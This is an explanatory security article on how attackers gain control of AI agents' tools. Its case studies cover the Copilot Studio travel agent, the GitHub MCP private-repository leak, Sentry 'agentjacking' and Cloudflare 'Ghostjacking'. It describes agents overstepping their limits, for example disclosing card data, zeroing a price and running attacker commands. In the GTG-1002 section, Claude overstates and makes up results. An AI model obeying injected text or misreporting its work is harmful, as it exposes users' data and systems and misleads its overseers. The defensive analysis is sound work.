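# Prompt injection, supply chain compromise and MCP zero-click exploits as ways into an AI agent's tools

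## How an attacker gains influence over an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, executing the model's tool calls and returning the results to it. A tool may search a mailbox, edit a file, run code, query a database or send a message. These tools let an agent finish jobs that would take a person many steps, but they also attract attackers. An attacker who has no password for a company's mail system may still be able to plant text that an agent with access to the system will read, or get software onto the machine where the agent runs.

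Since 2023, security researchers have documented attacks on commercial products that give an attacker influence over an AI agent's tools. These attacks all rely on a person or program trusting something that an attacker could write. In a prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that the model follows as though its user or operator had written it. In a supply chain compromise, the attacker tampers with software that the agent's owner installs and trusts. Other attacks exploit weaknesses around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Researchers call an attack zero-click if it works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything malicious.

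### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, by repeatedly computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. The software around the model carries out actions. When a user types a request, the software combines it with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools. The combined text is called the context, and it is all the text the model receives at that step. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. If the model writes a tool call, the software runs the function, in some products after asking the user for permission. It then adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the whole context. This loop ends when the model writes an answer that contains no tool call.

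The software, not the model, accesses the mailbox. It uses whatever credentials the user or the company gave it, so the mail system receives an authorised request. To use those credentials, an attacker needs only some influence over the text from which the model produces its next call, and that text includes every tool result. In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories. Developers intend the model to follow instructions in s and u and to treat d only as material to work on, but any sequence of tokens in C can in principle change what the model does next.

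### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

A developer can wire a tool directly into one agent, but MCP lets an application discover and call the tools of any compatible server while it is running. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the AI application (the "host", such as Claude Desktop) creates one MCP client for each MCP server it uses. The server is a program that offers tools and carries out the calls, and the client is the part of the application that talks to that server.

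A client begins by asking the server for its tool list. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list holds a single weather tool with a name, a one-line description, and a machine-readable input schema that requires a city name or zip code. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model writes a call with the tool's name and the city, and the client forwards it to the server. The server returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover, which the client passes to the model. The server's author writes the tool's description, so a hostile author can plant instructions there that reach the model before it calls any tool. A server may also change its list later, so a user who checked the tools at installation may not have checked the ones the agent has today.

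The Model Context Protocol documentation describes two standard transports for messages between client and server. With the STDIO transport, the client starts the server as a program on the user's machine and communicates with it through its input and output streams. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to the server's address. A local server usually serves one client, while a remote server usually serves many.

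An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from a configuration file. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher's 2025 blog post, describes this process in Claude Desktop. Each time the application started, it read the file, launched the server, requested the tool list and inserted the tools' names, descriptions and parameters into the system prompt. The researcher confirmed the last step by getting Claude to print that part of its prompt. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can choose a command that will run on the user's machine without the model's involvement, ordinarily with the user's own permissions, so the file deserves the same protection as a program.

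The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications ask for confirmation. Products have differed in how closely they follow this. In the 2025 tests by Embrace The Red, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call to an outside tool but not before calls to Anthropic's own tools, such as search. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, let users choose to always allow a tool.

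The protocol keeps servers apart. The full conversation stays with the application, and one server should not be able to look into another. But the application puts the output of all its servers in one context so that the model can combine, for example, a search result with a calendar entry. A sentence from a web-search server can therefore lead the model to call a mail server's send function, even though the two servers never communicate and the exchange breaks no rule of the protocol.

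### Why the model has no enforced boundary between data and instructions

Suppose an agent has one tool that fetches web pages and another that sends email. Its user wants a summary of a page about pruning apple trees. Somebody has added a sentence to the page asking any AI system that summarises the page to finish with the word "marmalade". When the model starts writing its summary, the context holds the first five items below, and the model adds the sixth.

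| Item | Where the text comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator | Standing instructions: help the user and be brief |
| 2 | The tool lists | Names and descriptions of the page-fetching tool and the email tool |
| 3 | The user | A request to summarise the page, with its address |
| 4 | The model's first output | A call to the page-fetching tool, with the address as its argument |
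| 5 | The web page, as a tool result | Several paragraphs on pruning, and the sentence about "marmalade" |
| 6 | The model's second output | A summary, which may or may not end in "marmalade" |

The application's code handles the fifth item as a tool result, but the model receives it as more tokens in a single sequence. The added sentence is worded as an instruction, like the user's request. Chat software generally marks where each item begins and what kind of item it is, but the marks are tokens too. One of the six classes of attack in Damianakis and Psounis uses text formatted to imitate a more authoritative source, such as the system prompt.

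Whether "marmalade" appears will vary with the model, the wording and the run, and it is harmless if it does. But suppose the sentence had asked the model to email the user's private data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses a page of that kind as his example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and he thought there was a very good chance that the model would comply. If it did, the sixth item would be a correctly formed call to the email tool, which the agent is allowed to use, and without a further check the software would carry it out like any other call.

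Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database query, the visitor can insert commands. Developers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no second channel for such text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

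Model developers train models to give more weight to some sources than to others. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the ranks from several vendors' documents: full authority for the provider's system prompt, a middling rank for the user, and none for web pages, tool outputs and uploaded files. By that ranking, the fifth item in the table should have no authority. But the ranking is a trained tendency that can fail on an unusual input, whereas an operating system that denies a program access to a file does so every time, however persuasive the program's text. NCSC's December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, makes the same point about training, detection and the marking of data, which all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one.

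Damianakis and Psounis put the attacker's problem as an optimisation:

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R ~ LLM(T(C, x))

Here x is the attacker's text, k tokens long, from a vocabulary V. The function T inserts x into the context C, the model produces a response R, and JUDGE checks whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in breach of the rules the model was supposed to follow. The formula uses a probability because the same context can yield different responses. The "sup" is the highest success probability that any text of that length can reach or approach. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10²⁵⁰ candidate texts, far more than anyone can try. A test in which one injection in a hundred succeeds therefore gives an average over the texts in that test, while an attacker can keep looking for a text that succeeds more often.

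### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) named prompt injection in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which discussed an example that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and write a mocking phrase instead, and the model wrote the phrase. Willison took the name from SQL injection, which also mixes trusted and untrusted text.

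In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions into the agent's own input to override those of its operator, as when a member of the public talks a company's customer service agent out of its rules. This differs from jailbreaking, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to obtain content the model was trained to refuse, while an injection targets the instructions of an application or a user. By the definition in Damianakis and Psounis, getting a translation tool to write computer code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. Willison thinks the confusion does practical harm because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking see it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and ignore it in their own products.

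In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion engines, and on applications they had built themselves. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat even when human visitors could not see them. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, because the text could determine whether and how the application called other services. They also observed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, without specifying the steps to reach it. The demonstrations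 were qualitative, so they showed that the attack was possible but gave little evidence of how often it would work.

Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by how the text arrives. An attacker can leave it where a search will find it, on a website, in a social media post or in a public code repository. Email is more active because the attacker picks the recipient, and the message goes straight to any assistant that processes the inbox. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which keeps most of the attack out of the original page. Or the attacker can trick users into delivering the text by altering what they copy from a website and paste into a chat. Pasted text arrives in the user's message, as in a direct injection, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim. The cases in this field make more sense when classified by author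 and victim, which makes pasted text an indirect injection.

### Supply chain compromise, zero-click attacks and tool misuse

A supply chain compromise reaches the victim through software, packages, plugins or updates that the victim installs and trusts. Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, but a tampered MCP server on the STDIO transport runs as soon as the client starts it, and it can read files or copy credentials without any tool call from the model. Attackers can also combine the two methods, since a package can contain instructions for the agent that works on it, and a prompt-injected agent can install a compromised package.

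A server can be vulnerable without being malicious. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that a server is ordinary code with ordinary flaws, such as failing to stop a caller from injecting system commands. An agent can now reach such a flaw, and so can an attacker's text through the agent.

"Zero-click" describes what the victim does in an attack, not how the attacker got in. Vendors and researchers use the label inconsistently. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, uses it for an attack in which an outsider emails an employee, who later asks an AI assistant to summarise the thread. The employee opens nothing suspicious and approves nothing, but the attack would not run without that request. Other attacks begin as soon as a message arrives. The difference affects estimates of risk because it determines whether the attacker has to wait for the victim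 to act.

Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its user did not intend. It is usually the last step in an attack, when the attacker's influence over text leads the agent to delete a record or send a file.

### The OWASP categories

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit-backed community that publishes free security guidance. Many companies use its top-ten lists as a baseline. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) launched a list for agents on 9 December 2025, after consultation with hundreds of contributors. Three of its categories bear most directly on the attacks described here, and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* briefly defines them. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), injected instructions or poisoned content redirect an agent's goals or plans. Tool misuse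 and exploitation (ASI02) covers harm done with legitimate tools, for example by chaining them unsafely or manipulating their outputs. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) are compromised or tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries and update channels.

One attack can belong to several categories. For example, an email that turns an assistant away from its task and makes it send out files is a goal hijack that ends in tool misuse. The launch post links goal hijack to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot; tool misuse to an incident with Amazon's assistant Amazon Q; and the supply chain to the exploit of GitHub's MCP server.

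The category assigned to the GitHub case is debatable. In Willison's account, the attacker did not need to tamper with GitHub's official server. An outsider could file an issue (a public bug report), and the server would pass the issue's text to the agent, which is an indirect injection by the definitions above. Sotiropoulos explains the category more broadly, as trust in external components that can alter an agent's behaviour. His example is a GitHub tool whose output an attacker has influenced so that it suggests further actions. This broad reading is defensible, but it means readers cannot tell from an OWASP number alone how the attacker got in.

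### The confused deputy and the conditions for data theft

The underlying weakness is an older security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program to use authority that they themselves lack. The NCSC recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and no longer comparing prompt injection to code injection.

The confused deputy problem explains why ordinary access controls do little here. When an agent requests a file from a mail system, the system checks whether the agent's account may read it. The account may, so the check passes, regardless of whose text in the agent's context led to the request. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which the agent has authority it was never meant to have. A coding assistant's powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker's request to that agent then opens or deletes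 a private repository. OWASP classifies this as identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). But an attacker can also misuse an agent that has only the permissions its owner intended. As Microsoft observes, an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

If the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, the risk depends on what a deceived agent can do. For data theft, Willison lists three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could control), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out (exfiltration). An agent that meets all three can be tricked into fetching the data and sending it to the attacker.

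Each condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send email to it. A tool that can load an image from a web address, or offer the user a link to click, provides an outward channel because the address can contain the stolen text. Willison listed fourteen products in which he had seen the attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. The model still followed the attacker's instructions after such a fix, but had no way to send the data out.

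That remedy works only if one company controls the whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. A person who adds a mail server, a web-search server and a file server may create all three conditions even though each server looked acceptable on its own, and no vendor can see the combination.

Willison's test covers only theft, so an agent can pass it and still do damage. In Sotiropoulos's example of tool misuse, a tool accepts plain-language requests to delete old items, and an attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent also sends data out, but the deletion requires only untrusted text and a tool that can delete, not an outward channel.

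## Direct injection: a travel agent that disclosed customer data

In a direct injection, the attacker gives instructions to the agent in conversation instead of planting them in an email or web page. The security company Tenable tried this on a travel agent its researchers had built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without writing code. The agent handled customers' bookings without human staff. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how a few typed messages got it to disclose other customers' card details and provide a free trip. The researchers had invented all the names and card numbers.

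### What the tester asked for

The reservations were in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing a company's documents and lists. The agent had three SharePoint tools. One created an item to record a new reservation, one fetched an item so the agent could send a customer a booking summary, and one updated an item so customers could change their dates or the number of guests. The agent could also consult a knowledge base with the prices of extras such as a spa day or a private tour. According to SecurityBrief, its instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

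The tester first asked the agent which tools it had, and the agent refused to say. The tester then reworded the request to look like part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent listed every action it could perform, with a description of each. The reworded request would fit Damianakis and Psounis's class of texts that imitate a more authoritative source.

The tester got the card details without disguising the request. Tenable had given the agent the tool that fetches a single item but not the one that fetches several, expecting this to limit each customer to one reservation at a time. When the tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the tool repeatedly and returned all three records in one message, including the card details. The restriction was poor anyway, because it only limited how many records a call could return, and the tool would fetch any reservation for anyone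 who gave its number.

The tester got the free trip through the update tool, which could change the price as well as the dates. The agent changed the price from $1,000 to $0 when the tester told it to. KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, which reprints Tenable's press release, attributes this to broad editing permissions that Tenable had meant for travel dates.

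Tenable built the agent it attacked, and it sells a product for finding weaknesses of this kind. It doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the test doesn't show how often such messages work. But the result depends little on clever wording. Each tool did what its configuration allowed, and Tenable reported no software flaw in Copilot Studio. Another company that configured an agent in the same way would rely on the model to refuse every such request.

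### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

With access control, a system decides whether to allow a request before serving it, using facts that the requester cannot change by talking, such as which account is signed in and what that account may do. The travel agent was a confused deputy. Its own access covered every booking, and SharePoint cannot have been checking which customer was asking, since it returned several customers' records.

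Only a rule in the system prompt made access depend on the customer's identity. The rule made a refusal more likely, but the model still had to apply it while the same context contained the customer's arguments against it. The model also had to recognise that the rule forbade fetching reservation 24 for an unverified stranger.

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably agents follow a rule of this kind. The IBM researchers added a rule to a simulated shop requiring the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so. They had another language model play a manipulative customer in 30 scenarios, each run four times. The attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against GPT-4o and up to 46.7% against Qwen2.5-70B.

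With a simulated airline's more complicated rules on cancellations and changes, GPT-4o gave way in 70% of attacks. An attacker can also come back and try again. From four runs of each scenario, of which c succeed, Nakash and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts works as

pass@k = 1 − C(4 − c, k) / C(4, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts, drawn at random from the four runs, are failures. Averaged over the airline scenarios, the figure for GPT-4o rises from 70% for one attempt to 83.8% for three.

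Newer models have the same weakness. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as customer service agents for a simulated retailer. Each agent's written policy explicitly prohibited what the customer wanted, and the customer never saw the policy. The agents failed in 28% to 48% of conversations. An agent also failed if it resisted the forbidden request but then did not complete a permitted one, so these figures are not pure attack success rates.

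Repeating the rule did not help. In a harder version of the test, where the customer first made a legitimate request, Hashemi Rad and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full policy again just before the attack. The combined failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it.

### The same agent with checks in its tools

The travel agency could have customers sign in on its website, which would pass their identity straight to the booking tool without going through the model. The tool would check who owns a reservation before returning anything. The agent might still be persuaded to request reservations 23 to 25, but the tool would refuse each one that did not belong to the signed-in customer. It could also leave the card number out of every record, since a booking summary does not need one.

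A safer update tool would accept only new dates and a number of guests. The booking system would calculate the price from its own price list. If the model wrote a call that set the price to zero, the tool would reject it. The customer might still persuade the agent to say the trip was free, which could start a dispute, but the price on record would stay at $1,000. Customers could still change the dates of their own trips as before.

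Tenable similarly recommends splitting data stores by sensitivity, matching permissions to the agent's purpose, and limiting updates to particular fields. The limits have to cover the contents of a tool call. As *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out, a policy may allow a transfer tool but forbid the amount the agent proposes to transfer, so a list of approved tools would miss the violation.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put checks like these in a separate program between the model and its tools. For each proposed call, the program decides by a fixed formula:

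allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

Each p is a permit, which places the call in a class of authorised actions. Each r is a requirement, for example that the order belongs to the authenticated customer. Each f is a prohibition. The program allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. A check that cannot run, for example because a record is missing, counts as a refusal. The program evaluates these checks against the company's database and a log of earlier events. The customer's wording affects the outcome only by changing which call the model proposes. The program ignores a claim in the chat that the customer has already approved something, because approval has to come through a trusted screen outside the conversation.

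The researchers tested the program with five small Qwen models on simulated customer service tasks that were not designed as attacks. It still stopped 268 calls that acted on something the customer did not own. Without the program, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, compared with none when it was running. When the program reported the broken rule to the model, the share of tasks completed did not change significantly (72.7% without the program, 70.9% with it).

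On a separate benchmark of deliberate attacks, the success rate of direct injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had let the agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything, so the program blocked every booking, payment or edit, whether legitimate or malicious. In the telecom tasks, where legitimate requests needed no changes, success stayed the same. Much of the protection therefore came from removing the agent's ability to make changes, which a travel agency could not do if it wanted customers to book trips.

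Checks in a tool can also miss facts that appear only in the conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested a defence whose fixed checks used the proposed call, the database and earlier tool results. It cut the average failure rate of their six agents from about 39% to 31%. Some of the remaining failures may be permitted tasks that the agents didn't complete, but the researchers note that such checks can miss violations that only the dialogue reveals. For example, a tool can look up who owns a reservation, but if the agency refunds customers who fall ill and the only evidence of illness is what the customer types, the tool has nothing to check the claim against. The agency would have to require a document or have a member of staff decide.

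The operator also has to write the rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools, and people reviewed and corrected each draft. Their guarantee covers only what those rules express, and it holds only if the records are accurate and every call passes through the program. System-level defences apply the same principle to whole agents.

### Which agents are exposed

Direct injection is worth attempting when the agent can do something the attacker cannot. If an employee's assistant opens files under her own account, getting it to ignore its instructions gives her no new access to company data. She may still learn what the system prompt contains or use a paid model for her own purposes.

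The travel agent was exposed because any customer could write to it and it had authority over every customer's booking. The same holds for other public agents that handle refunds, accounts or orders. An internal agent can be just as exposed if it has more authority than the staff who use it. For example, an assistant that answers questions about holiday allowances might use an account that can open every personnel file, so any employee could try to read a colleague's file through it. Tools like Copilot Studio make this mistake easier to make because the employee who builds the agent may never have had to think about permissions. Malware can also send the prompts, as it did to a local agent in the Cline case.

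### GTG-1002: when the attacker operates the agent

All of these checks depend on an operator who wants to restrict the person typing. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the person typing was the operator, and the victims were organisations outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

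The operators connected the agent to ordinary security-testing software through MCP servers. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests and divided the work into pieces that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them.

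Anthropic's public summary calls the deception a jailbreak, which is accurate because the attackers had no other operator's instructions to override. Permissions that protect a user from an outsider don't help when the attackers are the users. They would have approved any request for confirmation, and limiting the agent's access to the attackers' machines would have protected only the attackers. The victims depended on their own network defences and on Anthropic noticing the activity on its service and banning the accounts.

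Many security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little for them to check its claims. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which incident reports usually include. These are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. As Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, other organisations search their systems for these traces to find out whether the same attackers have hit them.

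Kevin Beaumont, a researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it. He also said that people had built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often several per second.

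The figure of 80 to 90% therefore rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on later campaigns. It names malware, has a heading for indicators of compromise, and notes that Microsoft had separately described one group's method of stealing data and delivering malware. It also reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. If so, the original account is easier to believe, but it still lacks published evidence that an outsider could check.

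## Public issues and error reports: the GitHub and Sentry cases

Tenable's tester could type to the travel agent because the agency had made it available to customers. Many agents take no messages from outsiders but may still read from a channel that outsiders write to. Some of these channels are useful only because strangers can write to them. Open-source maintainers want bug reports from people they have never met, and website operators want crash reports from the browsers of anonymous visitors. A false report might waste a developer's afternoon, but a coding agent that opens it may have the developer's access to private code, and the report's author can try to direct how the agent uses that access.

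Google Cloud warns customers who connect agents to its services about this risk, because coding agents generally run with all of their user's privileges. Researchers have demonstrated the risk with two indirect prompt injection attacks, one through GitHub and one through Sentry, both services that developers use every day.

### From a public issue to a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. It also publishes an MCP server through which an agent can read issues and files and propose changes to code. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works through the user's own account, so the agent can also access private repositories.

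Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, describe the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pac-Man game. They then filed an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done. They worded it as a suggestion for giving the game's author more recognition, and following it meant reading the author's other repositories.

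Acting as the owner, the researchers asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. When the agent reached the planted issue, it read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the game's public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, contained the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

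The table shows that GitHub had no reason to refuse any of these steps. The last column shows what would have happened if the owner had connected the agent with a token (a credential used in place of a password) limited to the game's repository.

| Step | Why GitHub allowed it | With a token for the game's repository only |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files an issue on the game's repository | Anyone may file issues on a public repository | Allowed |
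| The agent lists the open issues | The owner's token covers the repository, and the owner asked for the list | Allowed |
| The agent reads the private repositories | The owner's token covers them too | Refused |
| The agent opens a pull request on the game's repository | The owner's token permits proposing changes | Allowed, but the agent has no private files to put in it |

The owner authorised the second call by asking for it. Only the token authorised the third and fourth, because the owner had not asked for anything from the private repositories or for any change to the game. The agent was a confused deputy, and GitHub had no record of what the owner typed into Claude Desktop. With the narrower token, GitHub would refuse the third call even if the issue deceived the agent.

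GitHub already offers such tokens, as a commenter in the online discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out. The commenter also argued that anyone who gives a language model a credential should assume the model may do whatever the credential allows. This is sound advice, but even with a narrow token, an injected issue could get the agent to open a pull request with a harmful change to the game's code. If the agent also had a tool for reading files on the owner's computer, it could copy those files into the pull request instead.

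Invariant Labs considers tokens too rigid and recommends a rule that a separate program applies while the agent runs. If the agent calls a repository tool on repository *a* and later, in the same session, proposes a call on repository *b*, the program applies this test:

block the second call ⇔ owner(a) ≠ owner(b) or name(a) ≠ name(b)

The program does not have to judge whether an issue is malicious. In the demonstration, it would have stopped the first attempt to read a private repository, because the agent had already listed the game's issues. The owner could still use the agent on a private project in another session without issuing a new token. But the rule would also block a legitimate request to copy a function from one project to another, and it does not cover data that reaches the agent through other tools. Invariant Labs makes the software that enforces the rule, so the company has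 a commercial reason to prefer this approach to GitHub's free tokens.

A watchful owner might also have stopped the attack at Claude Desktop's confirmation prompts, since a request to open a private repository is odd after a question about public issues. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow" instead of checking each request.

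Milanta and Beurer-Kellner gave no success rate, but they showed with one successful attack that a single well-made server can be enough for an attack to work. Willison observes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone meets all three of his conditions for data theft.

### Agentjacking: a false error report that runs code

The GitHub attack ended in a leak. In June 2026 the Israeli company Tenet Security described another attack, which it named "agentjacking", that runs the attacker's program on a developer's computer. It goes through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps so developers can find what broke.

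A website that uses Sentry includes a key called a Data Source Name (DSN) in its pages. When something fails in a visitor's browser, the page uses the key to send Sentry a report. The key can be used to send reports but not to read them, and Sentry tells its customers that they can safely publish it. That advice was reasonable when only people and ordinary software read the reports, because someone with the key could fill a company's error list with junk but could not see its data or access its machines.

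Developers can connect a coding agent to Sentry's MCP server, which lets the agent search errors and investigate issues in detail, according to Sentry's documentation. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker copies the DSN from a website's source code and uses it to send Sentry a fake error. The error includes a section headed "Resolution" with a command to run. Sentry stores the fake error with the real ones.

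The attacker then has to wait for a developer to ask an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the list through the MCP server, finds the supposed resolution and runs the command, which downloads and starts a package the attacker published. The package runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the passwords and access keys stored on the machine, including those for cloud services and private code, and send them to the attacker.

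The false resolution looks like Sentry's own advice because the server returns the attacker's text as a section laid out exactly like those in Sentry's template. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Tenet produced this layout by putting formatting marks in the error's message and in the names of some of its data fields.

The attack worked against Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Hackread's *Agentjacking* adds that Tenet succeeded on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, which build and test code without a developer present.

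### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with a DSN that an outsider could find and use to submit a false error. Sentry's design allows this first step of the attack against any website that publishes its key. An organisation is in danger only if one of its developers has also connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands, so the number whose agents would act on the false error may be much smaller.

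The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time. Hackread reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, while Tenet itself says more than 100 agents acted on planted errors. These statements could all be true, but the news reports do not give the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent. The 85% probably covers only errors that an agent read, since an attack cannot succeed or fail if nobody asks the agent about the error. If so, it overstates the chance that a planted error leads to a theft.

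Tenet designed the attack, ran the tests and counted the results, and the news reports repeat its figures without an independent measurement. Tenet also sells protection for AI agents and, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, launched publicly in the same month as the report. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Tenet reports confirmed executions at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, which is stronger evidence than a demonstration on the researchers' own account. This evidence supports the claim that ordinary working setups are vulnerable better than it supports any particular percentage.

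Tenet's claim that no security product catches the attack also needs qualifying. Tenet argues that firewalls and similar products look for unauthorised behaviour, whereas here a developer's own agent runs a command with the developer's permissions. But a package that nobody at the company has used before, followed by a connection to an unfamiliar server, is something software can block. Agent-JackStop, Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, does so by denying outbound network access unless the user allows it.

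The weakness was known before June. In February 2026 the security company Snyk (2026) ran an automated scan of an add-on that lets agents read Sentry data. The scan rated the add-on medium risk because error events contain text from outsiders that could carry indirect instructions.

### Who could fix it

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific string. Hackread, which attributes its account of the exchange to Tenet, reports that the string is the text from Tenet's test. An attacker who words the false error differently would not trigger the filter.

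Sentry can't use the sender or the key to tell a forged crash report from a genuine one, because both come from a stranger's browser and carry a public key. Requiring a secret key wouldn't help, since the website would have to send it to every visitor's browser, where an attacker could copy it too. GitHub has much the same problem with public issues. It could stop strangers from filing them, but project owners would then lose bug reports they want.

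In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack to other services under the name "Ghostjacking". One of its examples shows the limits of screening incoming data. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other sites, offers a firewall that blocks and logs suspicious requests. Tenet put instructions in the part of a request that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The firewall correctly blocked the request but copied the instructions into its log. When a user asked an agent to review the log, the agent changed the site's address records so that visitors and email went to the attacker. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives a 90% success rate against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6.

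Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible. This count is more useful than the one for Sentry because it covers companies that had connected an agent. The researchers also found more than 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog, a monitoring service, which an attacker could use in the same way as a DSN. They say the companies acknowledge that they cannot fix the problem at their end.

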